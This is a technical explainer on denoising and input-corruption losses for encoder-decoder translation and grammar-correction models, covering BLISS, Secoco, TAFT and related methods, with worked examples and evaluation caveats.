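# How denoising losses on corrupted inputs affect the robustness and generalisation of encoder-decoder models

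## Encoder-decoder models, corrupted inputs and the question at issue

An encoder-decoder model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one or a learner's essay into a corrected essay. The encoder converts the input into a list of vectors, and the decoder generates the output from those vectors one piece at a time. Output quality often drops when the input contains typing errors, misheard words or unfamiliar subject matter, and one common remedy is to deliberately damage some of the training inputs. Developers can then train the model only to produce the usual output from the damaged input, or also to restore the input, for instance by naming the words that the damage removed. A denoising loss is a training term that rewards this restoration. The question is whether adding it makes a model more robust, or better on unfamiliar data,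 than training on damaged inputs alone.

### From tokens to a translation

Most work on the question uses the Transformer architecture, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A program first splits the text into tokens, usually subwords, keeping frequent words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. The paper's English-German model used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, shared between the two languages. Subwords let a fixed vocabulary cover any word, including misspelled ones, but a misspelling tends to change how the word is split. For example, "birds" may be a single token, while "brids" may become "br" and "ids", neither of which has much to do with birds.

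The model maps each token to a vector called its embedding, which has 512 numbers in the smaller 2017 model. Embeddings alone don't encode word order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes self-attention, the Transformer's main operation, as permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. Without position information, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same vectors in a different order. The model therefore adds to each embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position. If a token is moved, it gets the vector for its new position, so the model can infer its original position only from the surrounding words.

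The encoder of 2017 stacks six layers. In each, every position computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position, and takes an average of their value vectors, weighted by how well query and key match:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the keys, and the softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. After all its layers, the encoder outputs one vector $h_i$ for each input token, which also depends on the token's context. The decoder has a similar stack, with added attention layers that take queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's output. At each step, the decoder assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the next output token. It receives information about the input only through the vectors $h_i$, which is why several denoising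 losses act directly on them.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct output more probable. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, write the standard loss, the cross-entropy, in a form that for one pair of input $x$ and output $y$ comes to

$$L_{\text{main}}(x,y)=-\sum_{j=1}^{J+1}\log p(y_j \mid y_{<j},\,x)$$

where $J$ is the number of output tokens, the extra term belongs to a marker that ends the sentence, and $y_{<j}$ stands for the correct tokens before place $j$. A correct token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate.

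### Noise, domain shift and robustness

Noise means errors in the input. It can be natural, made by people or speech recognisers, or synthetic, generated by a rule such as swapping neighbouring words at random. A model trained on one rule's errors may handle those errors but few others, so only a test can show whether results on synthetic noise also hold for natural noise.

Domain shift is a change of subject or style between training and test data, as when a system trained on parliamentary debates is given a medical leaflet. The test data need not contain more errors than the training data. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) warns that grammar correction systems that do well on one kind of text may not do well on others, and calls for tests on native speakers' emails and literature as well as on learners' essays.

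Robustness is how little output quality falls under either condition, but the final score matters too. If one system drops from 30 points to 24 on noisy text and another drops from 27 to 23, the second is more robust by this definition, but the first is the better choice for translating noisy text because it still scores higher. Weak robustness is a long-standing concern in the field. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) still listed it among the critical deficiencies of translation models at the time in *Self-supervised and Supervised Joint Training for Resource-rich Machine Translation*.

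### The scores, and how large a difference matters

BLEU, the oldest of the usual translation scores, runs from 0 to 100. It counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference and penalises translations that are too short. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source, the translation and the reference. Robustness tests that use COMET need some care, because giving it the noisy source adds noise to the metric's input as well as to the translation model's.

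*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) made it much clearer how well gains on these scales predict human preference. It compared metrics with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When one system led by 1.06 BLEU, or by 0.26 on the 2022 version of COMET, people preferred it about 65% of the time. Agreement reached 80% at leads of 2.34 BLEU or 0.56 COMET. A lead of half a BLEU point matched human preference only 55% of the time, and no BLEU difference reached 90% agreement in the pooled data.

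Those thresholds pool two kinds of comparison. A difference of 2 BLEU points matched human judgement about 90% of the time when the systems were a baseline and its improved version from the same group, but roughly 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Experiments on denoising losses mostly compare one model with and without a component, as in the first case, so the pooled figures probably somewhat understate how reliable their BLEU gains are. A significance test is not enough either because, as Kocmi and colleagues point out, even a difference that no reader would notice becomes significant if the test set is large enough.

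Grammar correction has its own score, F0.5, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a system's edits that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the needed edits that it makes):

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}$$

The score gives precision twice the weight of recall, on the view that a wrong correction does more harm than a missed one. A system with 60% precision and 30% recall scores 50, while a system with 30% precision and 60% recall scores 33.

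There is no comparable table of human agreement for F0.5 differences, only evidence of how much the score varies. In *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Guha and colleagues (2018) trained one recurrent model (the type that preceded the Transformer) four times from different random starting points. Its scores on CoNLL-2014, the standard test set, ranged from 31.5 to 34.9. They concluded that gains of less than 2 or 3 points are doubtful unless researchers repeat the training. The choice of test sentences adds further uncertainty. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) resampled the same test set and found that only some published differences between systems were significant.

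Later models may vary less between runs. *Beyond Hard Samples* (2023) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 over five random seeds for a Transformer on perturbed CoNLL sentences. This result counts against the older warning only if the seeds varied the training as well as the perturbations. For a single run, a margin of 2 or 3 points is still safer.

### One sentence, three training regimes

Suppose a model translates "the old man feeds two birds" into "der alte Mann füttert zwei Vögel", and each word is one token. A program corrupts the English sentence by swapping the second and third words and replacing the last with a random one, which gives "the man old feeds two lamps". We call the clean input $x$, the corrupted input $\tilde{x}$ and the German translation $y$.

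| Regime | Input | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised training | the old man feeds two birds | der alte Mann füttert zwei Vögel | $L_{\text{main}}(x,y)$ |
| Augmentation alone | the man old feeds two lamps | der alte Mann füttert zwei Vögel | $L_{\text{main}}(\tilde{x},y)$ |
| Augmentation plus a restoring loss | the man old feeds two lamps | the same German; also "birds" at place 6, and original positions 3 and 2 for the words now at places 2 and 3 | $L_{\text{main}}(\tilde{x},y)+\lambda_{\text{tok}}L_{\text{tok}}+\lambda_{\text{pos}}L_{\text{pos}}$ |

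The loss in the last row follows *BLISS* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which adds two small classifiers on top of the encoder. One predicts the original token from the encoder's vector at a corrupted position (token recovery), and the other predicts the original position of a moved token from its vector (position prediction). Their losses, $L_{\text{tok}}$ and $L_{\text{pos}}$, are cross-entropies like the main loss, and the weights $\lambda$ set how much each contributes to the total loss.

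Some invented numbers show how the terms combine. Suppose the loss on the German sentence is 4.2 given the corrupted input. The encoder's classifier gives "birds" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6, and gives each of the two correct positions 0.5, for a combined loss of 1.4. With both weights at 0.1, the total is 4.2 + 0.16 + 0.14 = 4.5. Translation still supplies most of the training signal, and the restoring terms add a small signal directed only at the encoder. The classifiers have no use after training, and translation runs just as it would without them.

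Even with augmentation alone, the ordinary target already requires much of the restoration. "Lamps" gives no support to "Vögel", so to make that word probable the model has to infer from "feeds two" that some animal belongs there. To make "alte Mann" probable, it has to undo the swap. A restoring loss can still help, because it gives the encoder a direct signal about which place went wrong and what belonged there, whereas the translation loss reaches the encoder only through the decoder. But the restoring loss may also be largely redundant, and the table cannot show which is the case.

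The most important test therefore compares augmentation plus a restoring loss with augmentation alone. Comparing the full method with plain supervised training changes two things at once, and the corruption alone can change the score. Takase and Kiyono replaced random input tokens in English-German training and added no restoring loss. Averaged over seven test sets, their larger Transformer rose from 26.88 to 27.27 BLEU, while the smaller one fell from 26.59 to 26.38. A paper that reported only the difference from the plain baseline could attribute a gain or drop to the restoring loss when it came from the corrupted inputs. A fair test keeps the corruption, data, model size and training length the same, tunes both sides equally, and repeats the runs. Most experiments that come close to meeting these conditions date from 2018 to 2023 and used translation models that are small by today's standards.

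### From denoising autoencoders to BART

Training networks to repair corrupted inputs is an older idea than the Transformer. Cheng and colleagues trace it to Vincent and colleagues, who in 2008 described the denoising autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an original from a corrupted copy. An ordinary autoencoder, which reproduces its own input, can succeed by copying. Corruption prevents this because the network has to use regularities in the data to fill in what is missing. A decade later BERT, a Google model by Devlin and colleagues, made a version of this method the standard way to train text encoders. About 15% of the tokens are hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, class such masked language models as denoising autoencoders. They also note that BERT predicts each missing token independently of the others, which makes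 it awkward for generating text.

Two systems extended the method to the full encoder-decoder in 2019. In MASS, the encoder receives a sentence with a fragment missing and the decoder generates the fragment. BART regenerates the whole text, so the corruption may take any form, including deletions that change the length. Lewis and colleagues compared models trained with different kinds of corruption on SQuAD, a question-answering test. The model trained with spans of text replaced by a single mask symbol scored 90.8, compared with 85.4 for shuffling the sentences and 77.2 for rotating the document to start at a random token. Restoring missing words evidently taught the model more than restoring the order of sentences, though these results provide little evidence about the order of words within a sentence. The final large model was trained with both masked spans, covering 30% of the tokens,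 and shuffled sentences.

### Restoring before the task and during it

BERT, MASS and BART all use denoising as pre-training. The model first learns to repair large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains it on the task with the main loss only, which can overwrite what the model learned from denoising. Cheng and colleagues say this forgetting is part of why pre-training helps less, and can even do harm, in translation between languages with millions of sentence pairs.

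An auxiliary loss during task training differs from pre-training in its schedule and usually in its data. It is applied alongside the main loss until training stops, and in the BLISS design it needs no text beyond the task's own inputs. The model therefore gains no outside knowledge of language, and any benefit must come from making better use of the sentences it already has. Zhang and colleagues accordingly present their method as a complement to pre-training. Joint training falls between the two approaches, since it can bring unlabelled text into the same stage as the task.

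When the two losses are trained in the same stage, they update the same parameters. Cheng and colleagues argue that the self-supervised denoising signal is much weaker than the translation signal and is easily overwhelmed by it. According to them, simply adding the two objectives together performs little better than the translation objective alone. Increasing the weight on the denoising loss gives it more influence, but the encoder then uses more of its capacity to repair artificial corruption, which users don't ask it to do.

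## How token recovery, position prediction and related losses work

BLISS, the method in the worked example above, is convenient to examine in detail because it adds only a corruption rule and two classifiers to an ordinary Transformer. Other designs restore the input through edit operations, a second decoder or extra words in the target. Some train the encoder to produce vectors for corrupted text that are close to those for clean text, without restoring any words. The designs also differ in whether the main loss ever uses the corrupted sentence, which determines what counts as a fair control experiment.

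### How BLISS damages a sentence

BLISS first shuffles tokens within a short window, then replaces some tokens with others from the source vocabulary. Each corruption applies to a randomly chosen share $\gamma$ of the training sentences, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the task. If the sentences for each corruption are chosen independently, a share of 0.3 leaves 49% of sentences unchanged, 42% with one corruption and 9% with both.

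The next step is to decide how many tokens to damage. The upper limit is $\alpha L$, where $L$ is the sentence length and $\alpha$ lies between 0.08 and 0.15. Damaging the maximum number every time would show the model only one level of noise, so BLISS draws the number $l$ from a truncated geometric distribution:

$$P(l)=\frac{p\,q^{\,l-1}}{1-q^{\,m}},\qquad l=1,\dots,m$$

Here $m$ is the upper limit $\alpha L$, and $q=1-p$. With $p=0.2$, the value used for all tasks, each further damaged token is 0.8 times as likely as the one before. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one once the limit has cut off the tail. (The paper's text also allows $l=0$, but the formula gives a proper distribution only if the count starts at one.)

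With $\alpha=0.1$, at most three tokens of a 30-token sentence can be damaged. Dividing each of the three numerators by their sum, 0.488, gives the probabilities.

| Damaged tokens | Numerator | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.26 |

The average is 1.85 damaged tokens instead of three. BLISS makes a separate draw for each function. For shuffling, the most likely draw is a single token, which can't change places with itself, so unless the code treats that case specially, 41% of the 30-token sentences picked for shuffling keep their original order.

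The corruption is light overall. With $\gamma=0.3$, replacement changes about 1.9% of the tokens in 30-token sentences, compared with the 15% that BERT hides and the 30% that BART masks. The share is even lower in long texts, because the average number of tokens drawn levels off at $1/p$, or five. In a 600-token news article, the summarisation setting allows up to 90 replacements, but the typical number is about five.

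A very similar draw appears in pure augmentation. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *SwitchOut*, replaced random words in the source and target sentences and added no restoring loss. They looked for a rule that keeps corrupted sentences similar to real ones while making them as varied as possible, and that trade-off leads to an exponential decay. In practice, SwitchOut draws a number $n$ between zero and the sentence length with

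$$P(n)\propto e^{-n/\tau}$$

and then replaces each word with probability $n/L$. A temperature $\tau$ of about 4.5 would give the same ratio of 0.8 between successive counts as BLISS. SwitchOut differs in allowing zero replacements, in having no limit below the full sentence, and in letting the final count vary around $n$. Because the two corruption rules are so close, Zhang and colleagues could exchange one for the other and keep their classifiers unchanged.

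### The two classifiers

The encoder reads the corrupted sentence $\tilde{x}$ and produces a vector $\tilde{h}_i$ at each place. The token classifier multiplies this vector by a matrix $W_{\text{tok}}$ and applies a softmax, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The position classifier does the same with a matrix $W_{\text{pos}}$ and gives a probability for each of 400 possible positions. Written as quantities to minimise, the losses are

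$$L_{\text{tok}}=-\sum_i\log P(x_i\mid\tilde{h}_i),\qquad L_{\text{pos}}=-\sum_i\log P(p_i\mid\tilde{h}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the original token and $p_i$ the original position. In the English-German model, the vectors have 512 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,768 entries, so the token classifier needs about 16.8 million parameters and the position classifier about 0.2 million.

It isn't entirely clear which places in the sentence the losses cover. Zhang and colleagues describe the classifiers as restoring the perturbed tokens, but their published formula for the position loss sums over the whole sentence. This affects what the encoder learns. At an undamaged place, the right answer is the token and position that the encoder has just received, so copying is enough. Only the damaged places require the encoder to use context, and under the light corruption above they would be a small minority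 of the terms in a full sum.

The encoder has to infer a replaced token from context, whereas after a swap every word is still present and it only has to recover the order. The position target is an absolute index, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on how far a wrong prediction is from the correct position. If the correct position is 3 and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on position 4 or position 40.

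Restoring positions suits the decoder's attention, which averages the encoder's vectors regardless of their order. If the vector for "man", now at place 2, encodes place 3, and the vector for "old" encodes place 2, the decoder could receive the same set of vectors as for the clean sentence, even though neither word has moved back. The position loss pushes the encoder in this direction, though it doesn't force the rest of each vector to match its clean version.

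### The summed objective

The full loss for a corrupted pair is

$$L=L_{\text{main}}(\tilde{x},y)+0.005\,L_{\text{tok}}+0.005\,L_{\text{pos}}$$

These weights are one-twentieth of the 0.1 in the previous section's invented example. With the same invented losses, the total becomes 4.2 + 0.008 + 0.007 = 4.215, of which the restoring terms make up less than 0.4%. Their share is larger early in training. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 32,768 tokens has a loss of 10.4 per token, which adds 0.05 after weighting. A term's share of the loss is only a rough guide to its influence, because training uses gradients, which depend on how steeply each loss changes. But weights this small probably limit how much the model can learn from the restoring losses.

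There is a contradiction in how the paper describes this objective. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier augmentation methods for making the decoder predict from a perturbed input. They write that BLISS does not predict the target from the perturbed input "directly", and instead recovers the input with the encoder. Their own Equation 5, however, defines the main loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{nll}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}},\mathbf{y})=\log P(\mathbf{y}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

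which is exactly a prediction of the output from the corrupted input. (They maximise this quantity, so the sign is the reverse of the losses above.)

The encoder passes no repaired sentence to the decoder, so "directly" perhaps means that the restoring losses have shaped the vectors before the decoder uses them. The classifiers' predictions are used only to compute the loss, and the decoder reads $\tilde{h}_i$ with or without them. BLISS is therefore ordinary augmentation with two extra loss terms, and setting both weights to zero leaves only the augmentation.

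### Restoring order by naming the words

BLISS has a close forerunner in dialogue systems. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Simple and Effective Model for Multi-turn Response Generation*, wanted a small encoder-decoder, with a single attention layer on each side, to make good use of a long conversation. One of their four auxiliary losses shuffles all the words of one utterance and trains the encoder to restore the order. Here the target is a word rather than a position:

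$$L_{\text{order}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(w_i\mid\bar{U})$$

$\bar{U}$ is the shuffled utterance of $k$ words, and the model computes the probability of $w_i$, the word that belongs at position $i$, from the encoder's vector at that position. In the running example, the vector at position 2 has to predict "old", even though the input embedding there is for "man". With BLISS, the vector can still represent its input word while also encoding where that word belongs, whereas word-order recovery requires it to represent a different word, which in effect moves the words back to their original positions.

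The other three losses train the model to restore masked words (15% of each utterance), a whole masked utterance, and the order of shuffled utterances. The losses that involve predicting words use the same output layer as response generation, so they need no new vocabulary matrix.

In Zhao and colleagues' method, the four auxiliary losses together start with a weight of 1, which falls in equal steps to zero during training. The model then trains on responses alone. This lets restoration guide the encoder early on without competing with the main task at the end. The main loss always uses the undamaged conversation, and only the auxiliary losses use the damaged copies. Removing the auxiliary losses would therefore remove the damaged text as well, leaving plain supervised training. Such an experiment could show that restoration helps, but it couldn't separate the effect of the restoration loss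 from that of exposure to damaged text.

### Masked-token and replaced-token heads

BERT's task of naming masked tokens can also become an auxiliary loss, through a classifier, or head, on the encoder. Baziotis, Titov and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining Objectives for Machine Translation*, put such a head on the encoder of a denoising autoencoder, where the decoder was already regenerating the full sentence. For a set $M$ of masked places, the added loss is

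$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log p(x_t\mid x_{\notin M})$$

where $x_{\notin M}$ stands for the tokens left visible. They gave it the same weight as the decoder's reconstruction loss. It belongs to pre-training in their work, but nothing in the formula prevents its use alongside a task, and *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) does exactly that. It adds an output layer to the translation model's encoder and trains it on source-language text without translations, at the same time as the model trains on translated pairs. Its decoder also regenerates corrupted target-language sentences.

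Applying separate denoising losses to the encoder and decoder means processing each sentence twice during training, with a different mask each time. *Language-Aware Multilingual Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) avoids this with a method called concurrent denoising, which masks the sentence once and trains the encoder and decoder to restore the same missing tokens together, through one shared output layer.

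A mask symbol gives away where the damage is. Random replacement, as in BLISS, leaves the encoder to find the wrong token as well as to name the right one, which is closer to what happens with real errors. But a random word is often so out of place that finding it is easy. Replaced-token detection, which Baziotis and colleagues took from an earlier method for training text encoders, uses more plausible replacements. A separate network, the generator, fills in masked places by sampling from its own predictions, and the main encoder then reads the resulting sentence. For "the old man feeds two birds" the generator might supply "cats". A binary classifier on the encoder gives a probability $D_t$ that the token at place $t$ is original:

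$$L_{\text{det}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[r_t\log D_t+(1-r_t)\log(1-D_t)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the sentence length, and $r_t$ is 1 for an original token and 0 for a replaced one. (The paper's version omits the second logarithm, evidently a misprint.) Baziotis and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 25 to make up for its smaller scale. Guessing evenly between two labels gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 11 for guessing evenly across their English-German vocabulary of 60,000 tokens.

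Detection requires far less of the encoder than recovery because the encoder only has to flag "cats" as a likely replacement, not predict the original word, "birds". Because "cats" also fits the sentence, even an ideal encoder could only estimate the probability that it was replaced. Plausible replacements would also cause problems in ordinary augmentation, where the German target would still contain "Vögel" and the model would learn that "cats" can mean birds. The problem is milder in the pre-training of Baziotis and colleagues, where the target is the original sentence in the same language. They found that the detection loss lowered translation scores in most of their tests, while the masked-token loss often helped a little.

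They also tried using the encoder as the generator. The shared network then has to predict masked tokens to produce replacements, so the encoder gets a token-recovery loss without a separate head.

### Secoco: restoring by deletion and insertion

BLISS and the masked-token losses need the corrupted sentence to be the same length as the original, because each classifier makes a prediction for one existing position. Missing and repeated words break the one-to-one match between positions. *Secoco*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, handles these errors by training the encoder to predict edits.

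Their example is the sequence "abbd", which should read "abcd". The deletion labels 0, 0, 1, 0 remove the second "b" and leave "abd". The insertion labels 0, 0, c then insert "c" in the third slot, before the "d". Deletion followed by insertion can express any correction, including the two in the running example. To repair "the man old feeds two lamps", the model deletes "man" and "lamps" and then inserts "man" after "old" and "birds" at the end.

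The deletion predictor computes a probability for each token from its encoder vector:

$$p(c_i\mid x)=\text{sigmoid}(h_iW)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the token should go. The insertion predictor works on the gaps between neighbouring tokens. It joins the two vectors on either side and chooses from the vocabulary $V$ plus an empty token, which means that nothing belongs there:

$$p(w_j\mid x_{\text{del}})=\text{softmax}([h_j;h_{j+1}]Z)$$

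$x_{\text{del}}$ is the sentence after deletion, and the vectors in this formula come from encoding it. $Z$ has twice as many rows as each vector has dimensions, and one column for each choice. With 512-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of about 30,000, $Z$ has about 31 million parameters, nearly twice as many as BLISS's token classifier.

Training maximises a plain sum of three log-probabilities, with no weights to tune:

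$$\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(w\mid x_{\text{del}})$$

A sentence with several errors may need several rounds of editing, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues sample only one round per training example. They prepare the labels in advance by deleting tokens from clean sentences or inserting extra ones. They therefore train the insertion predictor on sentences after a correct deletion, never on sentences that contain the deletion predictor's mistakes.

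Secoco can run in two modes. In the end-to-end mode, the developers discard both predictors and translate the raw input, as with BLISS. In the editing mode, the model applies its own deletions and insertions until the sentence stops changing, then translates the result. It turned "We has things to to do today" into "We have things to do today" in one round and added the full stop in the next. Users can read these edits and see where a correction went wrong. The editing mode took an average of 2.3 rounds and 24 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 22 milliseconds for the end-to-end mode and 36 for a separate repair model placed before the translator. The two modes scored about equally well on translation quality.

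### Restoring through the decoder

Encoder classifiers make each prediction independently. A decoder can regenerate text word by word, so every restored word can depend on the previous ones and the output can have any length. The fullest version of this idea is the system of Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning*. An encoder reads the noisy sentence $t_n$. A denoising decoder then generates the clean source sentence $t_c$, and a translation decoder generates the translation $t_t$ with access to both. In every layer, the translation decoder attends once to the encoder's vectors and once to those of the denoising decoder, and it combines the two results, $A_n$ and $A_c$:

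$$A_t=W[A_n;A_c]+b$$

The reason for keeping both is that some apparent noise deserves to survive. An emoji might vanish from the cleaned sentence, but the translation decoder can still find it in the noisy one. The training objective, to maximise, is

$$\lambda\log P(t_c\mid t_n)+(1-\lambda)\log P(t_t\mid t_n,t_c)$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. Restoration and translation thus have equal weight, unlike the tiny share that restoration has in BLISS.

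This objective requires triples of a noisy sentence, its clean version and a translation, and almost no such data exist. Zhou and colleagues generated the missing parts by machine translation. For clean French-English pairs, they fed the English side to a model trained partly on MTNT, a corpus of noisy social media text, with a tag to make the output MTNT-style French. For naturally noisy French with an English translation, they translated the English back with a good standard system and treated the result as the clean French. Neither method guarantees that the two French sentences differ only in their noise. A back-translation may also use different words, in which case the denoising decoder can learn to paraphrase.

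The translation decoder also learns from cleaner vectors than it gets in use. During training, the denoising decoder receives the correct clean words, so the vectors are based on a flawless source sentence. In use, they are based on the denoising decoder's own predictions. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the denoising decoder changed the French for "double negative" to "double voie" ("voie" means way or track), and the translation came out as "double-track". In another, it changed the name "xQc" to "XVC", but the translation had "XQC", apparently a blend of the noisy and "clean" versions.

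The second decoder, which does the denoising, is still used after training. If the search keeps $N$ candidate clean sentences and $N$ translations of each, the system must score $N^2$ translations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues reimplemented the method as a baseline for Secoco and measured 21 milliseconds per sentence, no slower than the plain model. Two successive searches would normally take longer, so their version probably dropped the denoising decoder at inference, which would make it a different method from the original.

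*Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Passban, Saladi and Liu, 2020) proposes two ways to involve the decoder that need less computation. Both continue training an already trained model on text in which half the sentences contain one misspelled word, taken from published lists of real human errors. In one method, dual-channel decoding, translation and restoration share all decoder layers except the last. One final layer generates the translation and the other generates the clean forms of only the damaged words, with their losses weighted 0.9 and 0.1. The translation layer does not use the restored words, so any benefit to translation must come through the shared layers, and developers can remove the restoration layer after training without changing how translation works.

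Target-augmented fine-tuning, or TAFT, changes no part of the network. It appends the clean words to the translation. In the paper's example, the German sentence "alle anderen waren anderer meinung" ("all the others were of a different opinion") contains the misspelling "andare" for "anderen". The usual target is the English sentence, and TAFT adds "anderen" at the end. If $z$ is the list of clean words, the ordinary cross-entropy on the longer target splits into two parts:

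$$-\log p(y,z\mid\tilde{x})=-\log p(y\mid\tilde{x})-\log p(z\mid y,\tilde{x})$$

The loss on the translation tokens is augmentation alone, and the loss on the appended tokens is the restoring loss. The restoring loss needs no separate weight, because every token in the target counts equally. If one token is appended to a ten-token translation, restoration supplies about a tenth of the terms in the total loss.

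The second part also has a weakness, because the decoder has already received the correct translation, including "others", by the time it has to produce "anderen". It can recover the German word largely by translating back from English, relying little on how the encoder read the misspelling. A classifier on the encoder can't take this shortcut. At inference, Passban and colleagues stop generation at the end of the translation, so the appended words add no computation. The model must have some marker for that boundary, though the printed example doesn't include one.

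Restoring a misspelled word differs from restoring a randomly replaced one, as in BLISS. A random replacement carries no information about the original word, so the model has to recover it from context alone. A misspelling such as "andare" still resembles "anderen", and because the error lists contain common mistakes, the model may see the same misspelling many times. It can then partly memorise the corrections, which would help with those errors but gives little reason to expect improvement on others.

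### Matching the vectors of clean text

A model can also learn to neutralise noise without naming any word. Passban and colleagues call their version controlled denoising. They keep a frozen copy of an encoder trained on clean text. For each training pair, the frozen encoder reads the clean sentence and the main encoder reads the damaged one, and an extra loss penalises the difference between their outputs:

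$$L=0.75\,L_{\text{main}}+0.25\sum_i\text{MSE}\big(\text{REP}^{\,i}_{\text{main}},\text{REP}^{\,i}_{\text{frozen}}\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors, and REP is an extra vector that each encoder produces to summarise sentence $i$. The summaries are needed because misspellings change the number of tokens. "Anderen" is one token in the paper's example, but the misspelling "andare" is two, so the two encoders' token vectors can't be matched one to one.

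The summary vector, REP, makes the comparison possible but also weakens it, because the decoder never receives REP. The decoder uses the vectors for the individual tokens, which the extra loss affects only indirectly, through the encoder layers they share with REP. An encoder could in principle produce a perfect summary and still give the decoder a poor vector for the misspelled word. The loss adjusts the encoder's parameters and doesn't add a separate filter, although Passban and colleagues describe the mechanism as a filter that purifies the representations before they reach the decoder.

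Freezing the reference encoder has a purpose beyond saving computation. If both encoders could change, they could agree perfectly by giving the same vector for every sentence. *FAIR* (2025), a recommendation model, deals with this risk differently. It masks 10% of the codes in its input sequence and substitutes another 10%, then applies a triplet loss to the model's vectors. In its usual form this loss is

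$$\max\big(0,\;d(h,\tilde{h})-d(h,h^-)+m\big)$$

where $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the vectors for the clean and noisy versions, $h^-$ comes from an unrelated item, $d$ measures distance and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the noisy version is closer than the unrelated one by at least the margin, and a constant vector can't achieve that.

The earliest of the designs here replaces the distance with an opponent. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, worked with recurrent models and combined three losses on a clean sentence $x$ and a perturbed copy $x'$:

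$$L_{\text{main}}(x,y)+\alpha L_{\text{inv}}(x,x')+\beta L_{\text{main}}(x',y)$$

Both weights are 1. The outer terms are ordinary training on clean and perturbed input. The middle term involves a discriminator $D$, a small network that receives the encoder's output $G(\cdot)$ and estimates the probability that it came from a clean sentence:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=-\log D(G(x))-\log\big(1-D(G(x'))\big)$$

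Training updates the discriminator's parameters to lower this loss. It multiplies the gradient by −1 for the encoder, which updates the encoder's parameters to raise the loss. If the discriminator assigns 90% probability to the right answer for both sentences, the loss is 0.21. If it assigns 50%, which is no better than chance, the loss is 1.39, and the encoder has removed whatever the discriminator was using to recognise noise.

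Since the discriminator classifies one sentence at a time, this loss only makes noisy and clean encodings similar as groups, and doesn't require the encoding of $x'$ to match that of its own original $x$. The translation loss on the perturbed copy has to keep the meaning of the two encodings the same. Controlled denoising and the triplet loss, by contrast, compare each corrupted sentence with its own original.

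Cheng and colleagues' 2018 paper perturbs the input either by adding a small amount of random noise to every word embedding or by replacing a fifth of the words. It chooses each new word with a probability proportional to $e^{\cos}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. The stated aim is to pick words with similar meanings, but the formula as printed barely favours them. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a perfect synonym is at most 2.7 times as likely as a word with similarity 0. In a vocabulary of 30,000, a handful of synonyms would almost never come up. Unless the code restricts the candidates, these replacements are nearly as random as those in BLISS and, in 30-token sentences, ten times as frequent.

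### Costs and controls

The table compares the designs. The training costs follow from how each one works, not from measured times.

| Design | What the model restores | Part of the network | Added training cost | Left at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLISS, Zhang and colleagues | Original tokens and positions | Two classifiers on the encoder | Two output layers | Nothing |
| Recovery losses, Zhao and colleagues | Masked text and the order of words and utterances | Encoder, plus a small network for utterance order | Encoder passes over damaged copies until the weight reaches zero | Nothing |
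| Masked-token head, Baziotis and colleagues | Masked tokens | Classifier on the encoder | An output layer, and extra passes if it uses separate text | Nothing |
| Replaced-token detection, Baziotis and colleagues | No words, only "original" or "replaced" | Binary classifier on the encoder | A generator network | Nothing |
| Secoco, Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Deletions and insertions | Two predictors on the encoder | A large output layer and encoding of partly repaired sentences | Nothing, or both predictors in editing mode |
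| Second decoder, Zhou and colleagues | The whole clean sentence | A separate decoder | A full decoder and synthetic triples | Both decoders |
| Dual-channel decoding, Passban and colleagues | Clean forms of damaged words | A separate last decoder layer | One layer and a short extra output | Nothing |
| TAFT, Passban and colleagues | Clean forms of damaged words | The ordinary decoder | Slightly longer targets | Nothing |
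| Controlled denoising, Passban and colleagues | A summary vector | The encoder | A pass through a frozen encoder | Nothing |
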